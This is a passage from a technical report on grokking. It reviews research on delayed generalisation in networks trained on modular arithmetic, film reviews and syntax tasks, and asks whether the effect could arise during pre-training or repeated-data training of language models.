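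The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. If representation learning had begun only when the network started to generalise, it would have stayed level until then. For training examples, about 20% to 80% of the total fall came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. For unseen examples, the share was about 5% to 50%, depending on the task and the type of network. The low end of that range is close to what the lazy account predicts, because representations of unseen examples improved very little during the delay.

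By contrast, before the networks generalised, training pushed the readout in directions that suited the training examples much better than unseen ones. This bias peaked around when training accuracy reached 100% and faded as the networks generalised. It was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns throughout training, while the readout adapts faster and fits the training examples before the representation is good enough for new ones.

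This refines the lazy-to-rich account but keeps representation learning central to the arithmetic tasks. It also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general rule for addition forms gradually before the jump in accuracy. If the delay comes from a slow encoder, a network that starts with a good encoder should generalize without the delay.

The MNIST networks in *Omnigrok* seemed to count against that expectation, because they grokked despite starting with a good representation. Chou and colleagues re-examined one such run, with enlarged starting weights and 1,000 training images. They repeatedly trained a separate readout on the network's internal vectors to measure how much useful information the vectors contained. During the delay, the readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, which means training was making the representation worse.

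When Chou and colleagues went back to standard starting weights and the full training set, both the damage and the delay disappeared. They call the original MNIST result spurious. The network did generalise late, so the result still meets this report's definition of grokking, but the cause seems to differ from the cause in arithmetic tasks. Their findings suggest that a good starting representation helps only while training preserves it. Fine-tuning might also damage what a pre-trained model has learned, but they left transfer to new tasks for future work.

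### Four codes for the same numbers

The most direct evidence on ready-made representations comes from Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*. They trained a three-layer network on addition modulo 113, using 25% of the possible sums, and varied only how the numbers were encoded. The network received the encoded numbers as input and had to learn everything else.

| Code | What the network receives for each number | Result |
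|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 entries, one for each number, with a 1 for the number itself and 0 elsewhere | Groks |
| Binary | Seven binary digits | Improves steadily on unseen sums |
| Fourier | Sines and cosines of seven angles | Generalises perfectly while it memorises |
| Pre-trained | 128 values from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Groks |

A one-hot code carries no information about how numbers relate to one another, much like the abstract symbols in the original grokking experiment. Binary digits contain information about the numbers' order. The Fourier code places the numbers on circles, as networks that have grokked modular addition do, so it gave the network part of the solution. With this code the delay vanished, as expected under the conjecture.

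OpenAI's embedding model turns text into vectors, called embeddings, that reflect the text's meaning. These embeddings contain general information about integers, but the network given them still memorised the training sums first and generalised later, as it did with one-hot codes. Good general-purpose embeddings evidently do not always remove the delay.

Whether a representation is good depends on the task. The binary code removed the sharp, late jump in accuracy on modular addition but not on modular multiplication, although both tasks used the same numbers and binary digits.

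Part of the contrast may come from differences in settings. Xu and colleagues tuned the starting scale, learning rate and weight decay separately for each code, choosing the combination that reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums soonest. The starting scale was 0.5 for the Fourier code and 1.3 for the pre-trained embeddings, and the other settings differed too. However, this procedure favoured fast generalisation for both codes, and the network with pre-trained embeddings still grokked at the best settings they found.

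Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that a suitable code does more than move a network out of the lazy regime. They measured how fast the network's features changed during training and found a similar pattern with all four codes. They also report that grokking persisted even after they carefully tuned the scale of the starting weights.

### Embeddings from a smaller network

Researchers rarely know the ideal representation in advance, so Xu and colleagues developed GrokTransfer, a way to learn one with little compute. They first train a small network on the task until it does reasonably well on held-out examples. They then initialize a larger network with the small network's embeddings and train all of it as usual.

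In the modular addition runs, the small network represented each number with four values, while the larger feed-forward network used 128. The larger network's embedding table started as

E = A × B

where A held the small network's embeddings, with four values for each of the 113 numbers, and B was a random table that expanded them to 128 values. Training could then change both A and B.

With the transferred embeddings, the larger network improved on the training and held-out sums together, and the sharp late transition almost disappeared. The method also worked between different types of network. Xu and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network until it reached 30% accuracy on held-out sums, then put its embeddings into an eight-layer transformer. The transformer needed about 1,000 epochs to generalise, compared with about 10,000 from scratch. Training both networks took about 74 seconds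 in total, while training the transformer from scratch took about 393 seconds.

A two-layer transformer reached 95% test accuracy 46 epochs after it reached 95% training accuracy. With GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying part of each weight update, the delay was 1,119 epochs.

Xu and colleagues saved the small network's embeddings at eight points between epoch 100 and epoch 2,000 and used each set to start a larger network. The better the small network was doing on held-out sums when its embeddings were saved, the better the larger network did later. The larger network came close to perfect accuracy with little delay only when the small network had already begun to generalise. All the saved embeddings had the same size and went through the same procedure, so the benefit must have depended on what they encoded.

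They also proved a version of the result for a simple classification problem. Each example consists of 80,000 numbers. The correct label is the product of the first two, which are each +1 or −1, and the rest are noise of size 0.05. With 400 training examples, an ordinary network of 2,048 neurons fitted all of them by epoch 5 but started to generalise only around epoch 80.

An incomplete representation can be enough to remove a delay. A network of three neurons cannot score above 75% on this problem, because a perfect solution needs four, but it can still learn which inputs matter. The large network then receives the outputs of these three neurons for each example instead of the original 80,000 numbers. Under certain assumptions about the noise and the training settings, Xu and colleagues prove that the large network will, with high probability, fit the training examples and generalise almost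 perfectly after a single training step.

This is good evidence that ready-made representations can speed up generalisation, but it is a limited model of pre-training. The small network learned from the same training examples as the large one, so its embeddings suited the task exactly. It also had to grok before its embeddings were useful. GrokTransfer therefore moves the delay into a smaller network that takes less compute to train, but the combined training still has to find a representation. Pre-training also finds representations in advance, but from different data and for a different purpose.

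### Transfer from one arithmetic task to another

Transfer between tasks is closer to fine-tuning a language model. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports transfer experiments with modular arithmetic. The researchers trained transformers on a + b or a × b until they grokked, froze parts of them, and reused those parts for related expressions.

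Transformers grokked 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b faster when they started with frozen embeddings learned from addition. For ab ± b, a frozen transformer trained on multiplication had the same effect. These expressions are hard to grok from scratch, especially when the training set covers only 30% of the possible cases. The proposed explanation is that modular operations share periodic patterns, so a network that has learned one operation can reuse some of what it learned for another.

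The reused parts shortened the delay before grokking but did not remove it. They had learned a related task, whereas the embeddings in GrokTransfer came from the task itself. Because the reused parts were frozen, the network also could not adapt them to the new expression. If representations from a closely related operation only shorten the delay, representations from general text might help less with modular arithmetic and more with tasks that resemble the text.

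Other parts of a network besides embeddings can also carry over useful structure. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network until it generalised, then identified a sparse set of its connections. When they retrained the network from the same starting weights with only those connections, the gap between memorising and generalising nearly disappeared.

### From good embeddings to a pre-trained model

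The test with OpenAI's embeddings provides limited evidence about pre-trained language models because only the network's inputs were pre-trained. A full language model also has many pre-trained layers, which could turn its number embeddings into a form that suits the task better. Xu and colleagues also used embeddings of only 128 values, and longer ones might have carried more information about the numbers. A complete pre-trained model could therefore show a shorter delay than their network did, or none.

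Addition modulo 113 is also an unusual task. Ordinary text gives a model plenty of reason to learn that 112 is close to 113 and that both are larger than 5, but little reason to place numbers on a circle where 112 is next to 0. The one-hot and pre-trained codes may have led to the same behaviour because neither contained the information this task requires in a form the network could easily use. A task closer to ordinary text would better test what pre-training usually provides.

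The lazy-to-rich account gives a more precise prediction about such cases. If a pre-trained model's features suit the new task, the model can fit its training examples with those features and generalise at the same time. If they don't, the first of the three conditions for grokking holds, and a delay is possible as long as the dataset is a suitable size and fine-tuning begins lazily. Fine-tuning that barely changes the weights might well be lazy, so pre-training doesn't rule out this kind of delay.

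Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of the match between features and task in a small network. They kept the inputs and the network the same and changed only the correct answers. They ranked patterns of answers by how easily the network's initial features could fit them, then trained the network on patterns from different places in the ranking.

| Pattern of answers | Match with initial features | Result |
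|---|---|---|
| 1st | Very good | Generalises at once |
| 70th | Poor | Groks |
| 100th | Very poor | Never generalises with this amount of data |

If pre-trained models behave the same way, a poor match between pre-training and the new task could lead either to grokking or to permanent memorisation. Researchers who see no late improvement in a fine-tuned model would then need to check whether it generalised early or not at all. Only early generalisation would support the idea that pre-training removed the delay.

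In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues moved a network's starting weights slightly towards the final solution. The test loss normally rose at first while the network fitted its training examples, but even a small shift removed this rise. A pre-trained model might similarly need to start only part of the way towards a solution. However, the researchers based the shift on a solution they had already calculated for that same task, and general pre-training is not guaranteed to move the weights towards the solution to a particular task.

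On the quadratic function, networks whose initial features suited the task poorly took longer to generalise but ended with a lower test loss than networks with better initial features. The poorly matched networks had to learn new features, whereas the others could rely on the ones they started with. A pre-trained model might likewise generalise quickly with adequate features and never learn better ones.

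## Is language too complicated to grok?

Liu and colleagues suggested that the structure of language, as well as pre-training, might explain why large models had shown no clear sign of grokking. They wrote that the best representation for language might be much "messier" than the ones that solve arithmetic.

The right way of encoding numbers makes all unseen sums easy at once, but nobody has found a way of encoding English that does the same for unseen sentences. A model of English has to learn that "an" comes before a vowel sound, that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, that Paris is in France, and many other things, and learning one helps little with the rest. Even if it learned each of them late, its overall accuracy might never jump.

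Their conjecture about representations also supports the opposite expectation. If learning representations from scratch makes grokking easier to see, then language tasks that depend on word embeddings should be candidates for it, as Liu and colleagues noted. Small models trained from scratch on language can help settle which expectation is right, because they have no pre-trained representations.

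### What an average hides

Suppose a model has to learn 1,000 separate skills, each covering an equal share of the training and test examples. It fits the training examples for the first skill at step 100, those for the second at step 200, and so on up to step 100,000. The model groks every skill, which means it fails on all the unseen examples of that skill until 10,000 steps after it fitted the training examples, and then gets all the unseen ones right.

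Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the averages at step t are

training accuracy = t/100,000

test accuracy = (t − 10,000)/100,000

| Step | Skills fitted | Skills generalised | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| 110,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Test accuracy rises steadily, by a tenth of a point every 100 steps, because averaging across skills hides the jump each one makes from 0% to 100% in a single step. The delay is still visible, because for most of the run test accuracy is 10 points below training accuracy and reaches any given level 10,000 steps later.

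It can make the delay hard to recognise, though, because a steady gap of 10 points looks like ordinary overfitting. By the time the model has fitted its last training example, it already gets 90% of the unseen ones right, even though every one of its skills groks. To tell grokking from overfitting, researchers would have to keep training until the gap closed, or measure the skills separately.

The gap depends on the length of the delay relative to the period over which the model learns its skills. With a delay of 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, the gap would be one point and easy to miss. With a delay of 200,000 steps, the model would fit everything by step 100,000 but get no unseen example right until after step 200,000, which would clearly be grokking. Complexity can therefore hide grokking only if the delays are also fairly short.

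Several studies suggest that models of language make many separate gains. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. In both artificial arithmetic and English text, some groups improved abruptly, which the averaged loss had obscured. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences with a tree-like structure. The networks learned the relations between symbols in order of distance, one level of the tree at a time.

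*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. When the researchers suppressed one of BERT's usual attention patterns, the model improved in bursts, first in its use of long stretches of context and then in its use of shorter ones, while its overall loss fell smoothly. Ordinary BERT seemed to make these gains together, although the researchers had fewer checkpoints from that part of training and may have missed differences in timing. Gains in language can therefore come in bursts, but a burst alone is not evidence of a delay.

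### A delay on 1,000 film reviews

*Omnigrok* includes a language task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews come from the IMDb dataset, a standard collection of 50,000. Liu and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most common words and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier words.

The network trained on 1,000 reviews, with starting weights six times the standard size and a weight decay of 1. It fitted them within about 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. Its accuracy on held-out reviews rose less sharply than accuracy did on arithmetic or handwritten digits. With standard starting weights, the network generalised early and improved little after fitting the training reviews.

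The second run also had no weight decay, so two settings changed at once. The larger weights are still the more likely cause of the delay, because according to Liu and colleagues, weight decay helps an oversized network generalise sooner. Both networks had to learn their word embeddings during training but only one showed a delay, so learning representations from scratch was evidently not enough to produce grokking here.

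Liu and colleagues concluded that enlarging the weights could not produce grokking when the network was trained on the full set of reviews. When the weights were very large, error rose on both the training reviews and the held-out ones. Their explanation of grokking requires a range of weight norms in which the network fits its training examples but fails on others, and there was no such range.

*Grokfast* (2024) repeats the film-review experiment to test a method for speeding up grokking. The LSTM again generalised late, so the effect is reproducible, but it also started with the same artificially enlarged weights.

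### A leap after 350,000 steps

Zhu and colleagues went further with the same idea. They trained a single-layer transformer from scratch on about 21,000 IMDb reviews. To induce grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by 10, set weight decay to a weak 0.01, and switched off dropout, a technique that discourages memorising by disabling random parts of the network during training.

The network had memorised its training reviews by about step 20,000. Its accuracy on the test reviews stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, until about step 350,000, then jumped to about 87%. Each step used 128 reviews, so by then the network had trained on each review roughly 2,100 times. This run passes all three tests for grokking on text that people wrote for other people.

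Much of the delay may simply be the time the network needed to get rid of its extra weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, the weight-norm formula gives the time to undo a tenfold enlargement as

ln(10)/(0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 230,000 steps

The calculation ignores how the training loss changes the weights, so it is only a rough guide, but Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit it reasonably well. The weight norm rose while the network was memorising, then fell steadily until test accuracy jumped. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and a larger starting scale made it generalise later. Zhu and colleagues also report that finding settings that worked took extensive experimentation, and that unsuitable combinations produced no grokking.

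The leap is a problem for the complexity argument, because accuracy on real text did switch from failure to success. The oversized weights may explain this. If the network couldn't use any of what it had learned about reviews until its weights had shrunk, its separate skills would all have appeared at about the same time. Judging reviews is also a simple language task with only two possible answers, and a few words such as "wonderful" or "dreadful" often settle it. Predicting the next word requires a much wider range of knowledge.

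### How the amount of text changes the delay

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of reviews to find the critical data size, expecting the same three regimes as in arithmetic.

| Regime | Expected behaviour | What happened with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Memorises only | About 67% test accuracy on IMDb |
| About enough | Memorises, then generalises late | Late generalisation on IMDb, and on a tenth of Yelp |
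| More than enough | Memorises and generalises together | No clear delay on larger shares of Yelp |

The Yelp dataset has about 352,000 business reviews in its training set. Zhu and colleagues produced grokking with 10% of them, about 35,000 reviews. With larger shares, the delay in generalization disappeared, even though the starting weights were still ten times the usual size. Training on a tenth of the reviews lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the network needed far less than the full set for most of what it learned.

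Training on more reviews narrowed the gap between memorisation and generalisation. The network took longer to memorise the larger set, unlike in arithmetic, and needed fewer steps to generalise from it.

The boundaries between the regimes were also less distinct than in arithmetic. With too few reviews, the network still reached 67% accuracy, well above guessing, and it improved gradually as the training set grew. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the review datasets were larger to begin with and because language requires messier representations than addition, but they didn't test these explanations separately. The network may have improved gradually because it was learning many partial regularities, some of which need more examples than others, but the difference in dataset size could also explain it.

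Zhu and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes on IMDb and found that larger ones needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy. On a fixed number of reviews, some smaller networks beat slightly larger ones. Researchers usually find the opposite with language models. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their unusual settings made the task especially hard, so the result may not apply to models trained in the normal way.

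They call their last case instruction tuning, which normally means fine-tuning a pre-trained model on instructions and good responses. But they trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on 6,500 examples of a single task, answering questions about medical research. The network again went from slow to fast generalisation as they added data, though its training accuracy fluctuated more than it did on the reviews. The experiment extends the finding to another kind of text but doesn't show what happens when a pre-trained model is instruction-tuned.

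### Is grokking hidden in large models?

From these results, Zhu and colleagues argue that grokking is a fundamental part of learning that is normally hidden in large models. They say it is hidden because large datasets make a model generalise too fast for any delay to be visible, and because large models use many techniques that discourage overfitting, whereas their own network used only weight decay. They compare their settings to a "magnifying glass" that slows learning enough to make the delay visible.

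The comparison assumes that the model already has a delay to magnify. If a model normally fits its training data and generalises at the same time, changing its starting weights creates a delay instead of revealing one. Zhu and colleagues' experiments show that a small network can grok on real text under particular conditions, but not that a large model does so unnoticed under ordinary ones. To show that, someone would have to find the delay in an ordinary training run, for example by tracking separate groups of examples, as in the 1,000-skill case.

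Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not simply apply their method to a model with, say, 7 billion weights. They expect that weaker weight decay and smaller datasets might do little to slow such a model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same research in their survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*. They note that grokking on real-world tasks often requires large starting weights and weak weight decay, and cite Zhu and colleagues for the view that massive datasets make grokking less likely in large language models.

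### Grammar learned late

One line of research has found late learning in language without enlarging the weights. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks where two different rules fit all the training examples. In one of them, the model has to turn a statement into a question. Consider this statement:

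"The dog will chase the cat that can swim."

Two rules turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into the correct question, "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "will" in this sentence, but they differ on "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the first auxiliary there gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Linguists call the correct rule hierarchical because it depends on how the phrases fit inside one another, and the other rule linear because it depends only on word order.

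Murty and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 artificial English examples that were compatible with both rules. They then tested it on 1,000 new sentences that resembled the training examples and 10,000 for which only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. They did the same with two other tasks, changing a past-tense verb to the present so that it agrees with its subject and closing nested brackets. They trained each model for at least 300,000 steps.

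Accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kind levelled off early. At that point, where researchers commonly stop training, average accuracy on the harder sentences was under 40% for questions and under 50% for verbs. With more training, it rose to nearly 90% for questions and nearly 80% for verbs. Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests, which Murty and colleagues attribute largely to stopping training too soon. Networks with very few or very many layers rarely succeeded.

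Shrinking weights don't explain this delay, because the weight norm grew throughout training at every depth, whether or not the network went on to learn the hierarchical rule. But the networks at the successful depth processed sentences in the most tree-like way, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases.

Murty and colleagues call the effect structural grokking and describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. It isn't grokking by the definition used here, because when the network had fitted its training examples, it could already handle new sentences of the same kind, which it could not have done by memorising examples one by one. It failed only on sentences with a different structure. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) make the same distinction in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. In structural grokking, a model moves from one general rule to another, whereas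 in classic grokking it moves from memorised answers to a rule.

The result is still relevant to language models because it shows that improvement on a language task can come long after every ordinary measure of progress has levelled off. The improvement was gradual when averaged over 10 networks with different random starting weights, but that average could hide sharper changes in individual runs, just as an average over skills can.

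### Why the wrong rule comes first

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause of the delay by comparing several ways of training networks on five tasks, including German questions and the passive voice. Only networks trained to predict every word in the sequence, as language models are, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, and they learned it late in all five tasks. Networks trained to produce only the answer often never learned it. Even networks trained to predict every word averaged about 75% accuracy on English questions, because only some of the five runs reached 100%.

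They then searched for each rule inside the network by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. By about step 6,000, they could find a smaller network within the full one that followed the linear rule. By about step 9,000, they found another that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, while the full network still got 5% of the harder sentences right. Both smaller networks remained for most of training, and the full network's behaviour gradually moved towards the hierarchical rule. They found neither when they ran the same search on untrained networks.

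This resembles modular addition, where the general rule also forms well before accuracy improves. However, Ahuja and colleagues removed the delay by adding 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. The network then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find the linear rule in it. The delay therefore depended on training data that fit both rules. Ordinary English contains plenty of sentences that rule out the linear rule, so a model trained on it should be less likely to adopt that rule.

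Qin and colleagues repeated such experiments with 50 different random starting points and found that the outcome depended on the mixture of training sentences. They trained the networks both to form questions and to copy statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When nearly all the statements had such a clause, most networks learned the rule. With a mixture of both kinds, many runs swung back and forth between the rules, and those that settled scored either 100% or 0% on the harder sentences.

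When the training data had no competing kinds of sentences, the networks learned one rule or the other straight away. Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the training data, which keeps training unstable and lets the networks switch rules late.

They also varied the number of sentence structures among the copied statements while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. All of these statements had a clause in the middle.

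| Different structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Handles familiar structures but not new ones |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable; accuracy on the harder sentences swings up and down |
| 50 or more | Settles reliably on the hierarchical rule |

This resembles the pattern in arithmetic, where grokking appears with an intermediate amount of data, except that here the variety of the data mattered while its quantity stayed the same. Qin and colleagues suggest that classic grokking might also arise at intermediate levels of variety, where the data is too varied to memorise easily but not varied enough for a model to learn a rule quickly.

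It is hard to say where ordinary text falls on this scale. It contains far more than 50 sentence structures, which should help a model learn general rules early. But it also mixes simple and complex sentences, and such mixtures produced the instability in these experiments. Rare constructions might have only a handful of examples even in a very large body of text, so a model could conceivably learn common grammar at once and rarer patterns late. The networks in these experiments had a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks together.

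## Does a single pass over a very large corpus leave room for grokking?

The large supply of data might explain an absence of grokking from pre-training itself, which inherited representations can't. In the 2022 forum discussion of *Omnigrok*, one commenter pointed out that networks grok when they train for a long time on little data, whereas large models usually train on a very large dataset once, or at most a few times. Larger networks and datasets also seemed to need larger starting weights to grok, so the commenter thought it unlikely that any large model was in the range where grokking occurs.

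The small networks described earlier trained on each example thousands of times before they grokked. A model that trains on each document once has little opportunity to fit its training text while failing on other text, then improve on the other text much later. This would be true whether its representations were good or bad.

### Why memorising gets more expensive

Varma and colleagues argue, as described earlier, that more data favours general rules because it increases the weights needed for memorising but not for applying a general rule. They compare the two solutions by efficiency, which is how high a score a network can give the correct answer with weights of a given norm. Training raises this score because confident correct answers reduce the loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Over time, the network therefore comes to rely on the more efficient solution.

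To check this, they measured the two solutions in separate networks. Some networks trained on sums with random answers, so they could only memorise. Others trained on enough real sums to learn the rule, and the researchers confirmed that sines and cosines accounted for more than 95% of these networks' output. The norm needed to reach a given score rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks but stayed the same in the networks that had learned the rule. Results varied a lot between random starting points, but the pattern was clear.

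If the amount of data determines which solution needs smaller weights, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when it is trained on less data. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full addition table until it was always right, then continued training it on a small part of the table. When that part was below the critical data size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy changed sharply around the critical size, at the same place for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this, because the critical size depends only on which solution needs smaller weights. They found the same behaviour on several other tasks.

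Ungrokking is hard to explain by representations alone. The network began its second round of training with an excellent representation of the numbers but still lost the ability to add unseen ones. A good representation evidently lasts only if the training data supports it.

Varma and colleagues found partial grokking near the critical size, but it was hard to produce. They looked for it in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six runs ended with a late, partial improvement. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, so a network that seems stuck may still improve.

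Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic settings too, but without the same sharp switch. A language model must learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these skills probably differ widely in how quickly it learns them and how large its weights must be to perform them. Modular addition has one solution that the network learns quickly but that needs large weights, and another that it learns slowly but that needs smaller ones, with nothing in between. Their theory also relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it.

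Even if a rule is efficient, a network could memorise first, so generalisation could still be delayed. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues made the network memorise and learn the rule at the same speed, and training and test loss then fell together. Whether there is a delay therefore depends on how fast a network memorises compared with how fast it finds the rule.

### A race between memorising and generalising

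Song and Ye measured these two speeds separately in small transformers of many sizes. They measured generalising by the number of epochs a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out modular division, and memorising by the number it needed to reach 99% accuracy on examples with random answers, which follow no rule. The random dataset contained as much information as the division examples would if the model had to store every answer.

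They first estimated that a model can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For division modulo 113, half the table is 6,328 examples, and storing each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a model needs roughly 55,000 weights to memorise them all. Many of the models that generalised immediately were larger than this, so grokking did not simply begin at the size where a model could memorise the examples.

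The time to memorise depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

A model takes about 37 epochs to memorise a dataset that fills 10% of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that fills 50%. Larger models therefore memorise a given dataset much faster. They also generalise faster, but at first generalisation speeds up less steeply with size than memorisation does. Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

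Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the predicted sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the sizes at which all ten runs first showed a delay. But the predictions were consistently too high, typically by about 48%. The link also held when Song and Ye varied the weight decay, learning rate, share of the table or arithmetic operation, though the size of the error changed. Their tests with different starting scales and numbers of layers were inconclusive.

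They then extended the fitted trends to larger primes. A larger table takes longer to memorise, while the time to generalise hardly changes, so the range of model sizes that grok should narrow and eventually disappear. The predicted point is a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), or about 14,000 training examples. Above that prime, no model size should grok in every run.

The prediction was roughly right. No model size tested showed a delay in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199. At 173, 181 and 191, there were five cases in which a model size did. The study therefore supports the claim that enough data can remove consistent grokking at every model size, at least when the model trains on half of an arithmetic table.

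A rough calculation suggests that language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. The common Chinchilla guideline recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. At 0.785 bits per weight, a model trained this way could store about 0.04 bits per token. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates that even an ideal model would have a loss of 1.87 on web text, leaving about 2.7 bits per token that no rule can predict. The model could therefore store the unpredictable part of only about 1.5% of its text. Storage per weight may be quite different in large language models, and Song and Ye have not tested their method on natural text, but there would still be a shortfall even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

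### How long would weight decay take?

The weight-norm account gives another way to compare pre-training with arithmetic tasks. By the earlier formula, weight decay alone takes ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps to shrink the norm from w₀ to w_c.

Suppose a model has a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the usual default in pre-training. Halving its norm would take

ln(2)/(0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 23,100 steps

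The same calculation gave 693 steps for the addition experiments. Some pre-training recipes would be faster still. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, searched for the best settings for training language models repeatedly on 200 million tokens, and their choices give these times:

| Model size (weights) | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to halve the norm |
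|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 0.8 | 289 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 1.6 | 144 |
| 600 million and 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 3.2 | 217 |

These figures assume a constant learning rate. Kim and colleagues lowered theirs during training, so the real times would be longer, perhaps twice as long on average.

None of these numbers predicts when a language model should grok, because the formula starts from a network that has already fitted its data. Truong and colleagues write each update as

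new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × gradient + η × noise

Here λ is the weight decay, and the gradient measures how the training loss changes with each weight. The noise comes from using a different batch of examples at each step. Their analysis applies to a network that can reach zero training loss, which leaves only a small gradient to oppose weight decay.

During pre-training, the loss never gets near zero, and each new batch contains words that the model fails to predict. The gradient therefore keeps changing the weights and can make them grow as fast as weight decay shrinks them. In Truong and colleagues' analysis, noise alone also keeps the squared norm from shrinking below about ησ²/λ, where σ is the size of the noise. A language model's norm may therefore settle where these forces balance, without approaching a critical value. The estimate of 23,100 steps assumes that nothing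 opposes weight decay.

### Passages that recur

Even if a model trains on a corpus only once, the corpus can contain many copies of the same passage, such as a software licence or a famous speech. Developers remove many duplicates, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes this as a central tool for building pre-training corpora. But the remaining duplicates could appear the hundreds of times that grokking seems to need, and a model that can store 1.5% of its text has room to memorise some of them.

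In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), researchers deliberately repeated part of the training text. With only 10% of the data repeated, loss on held-out text fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Loss peaked while the models were memorising the repeated part. In one case, with 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million weights performed like models 0.55 times their size, though training past the peak improved them.

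Here, held-out loss did recover after memorisation. But 90% of the data was not repeated, so the models could learn from fresh text throughout. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that they eventually found a general rule in the passages they had memorised. The temporary rise in loss may instead have occurred because the models used capacity to memorise those passages.

Individual tokens can follow a similar course in ordinary pre-training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked tokens that models became worse at predicting as training went on. One group of these tokens was selected using a model with 6.7 billion weights. Larger models also got worse at predicting them, but only the largest, with 175 billion weights, later improved. This late gain is hidden in the average loss, but it doesn't pass the tests for grokking because the researchers did not first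 establish that the model had memorised examples of a rule behind those tokens.

Rare facts are a less promising case for grokking than duplicated passages. If a fact appears in three documents, a single pass trains the model on it three times. The model might memorise one wording and later learn to use the fact in other wordings, but three examples may be below the critical data size for that fact. More documents would add repetition, but also variety, which makes it easier for the model to learn the fact in a general form straight away.

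### Training on the same text on purpose

Single-pass training may become less common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3%, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold. Developers who want to use that power will have to repeat text or find new sources of text.

Repeating the training data a few times seems fairly safe. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* summarises earlier work in which repeating data for up to four epochs was nearly as useful as training on fresh text. The developers of Galactica, a family of scientific language models, trained on 106 billion tokens for 4.25 epochs and stopped when held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found similar rises at the start of new epochs in its largest models, but they were temporary, so Galactica might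 have improved with more training. These rises are too small and brief to count as the delay in grokking.

With more repetition, models overfit. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 epochs reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16, after which the loss rose until the end of the run.

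Repeating data can severely worsen a model's predictions on held-out text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a model with 336 million weights trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for 32 epochs. Its held-out loss fell to 4.89 by about epoch 5 and then rose to 7.61, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token fell by a factor of about 15. Randomly replacing some tokens during training reduced the rise but did not reverse it.

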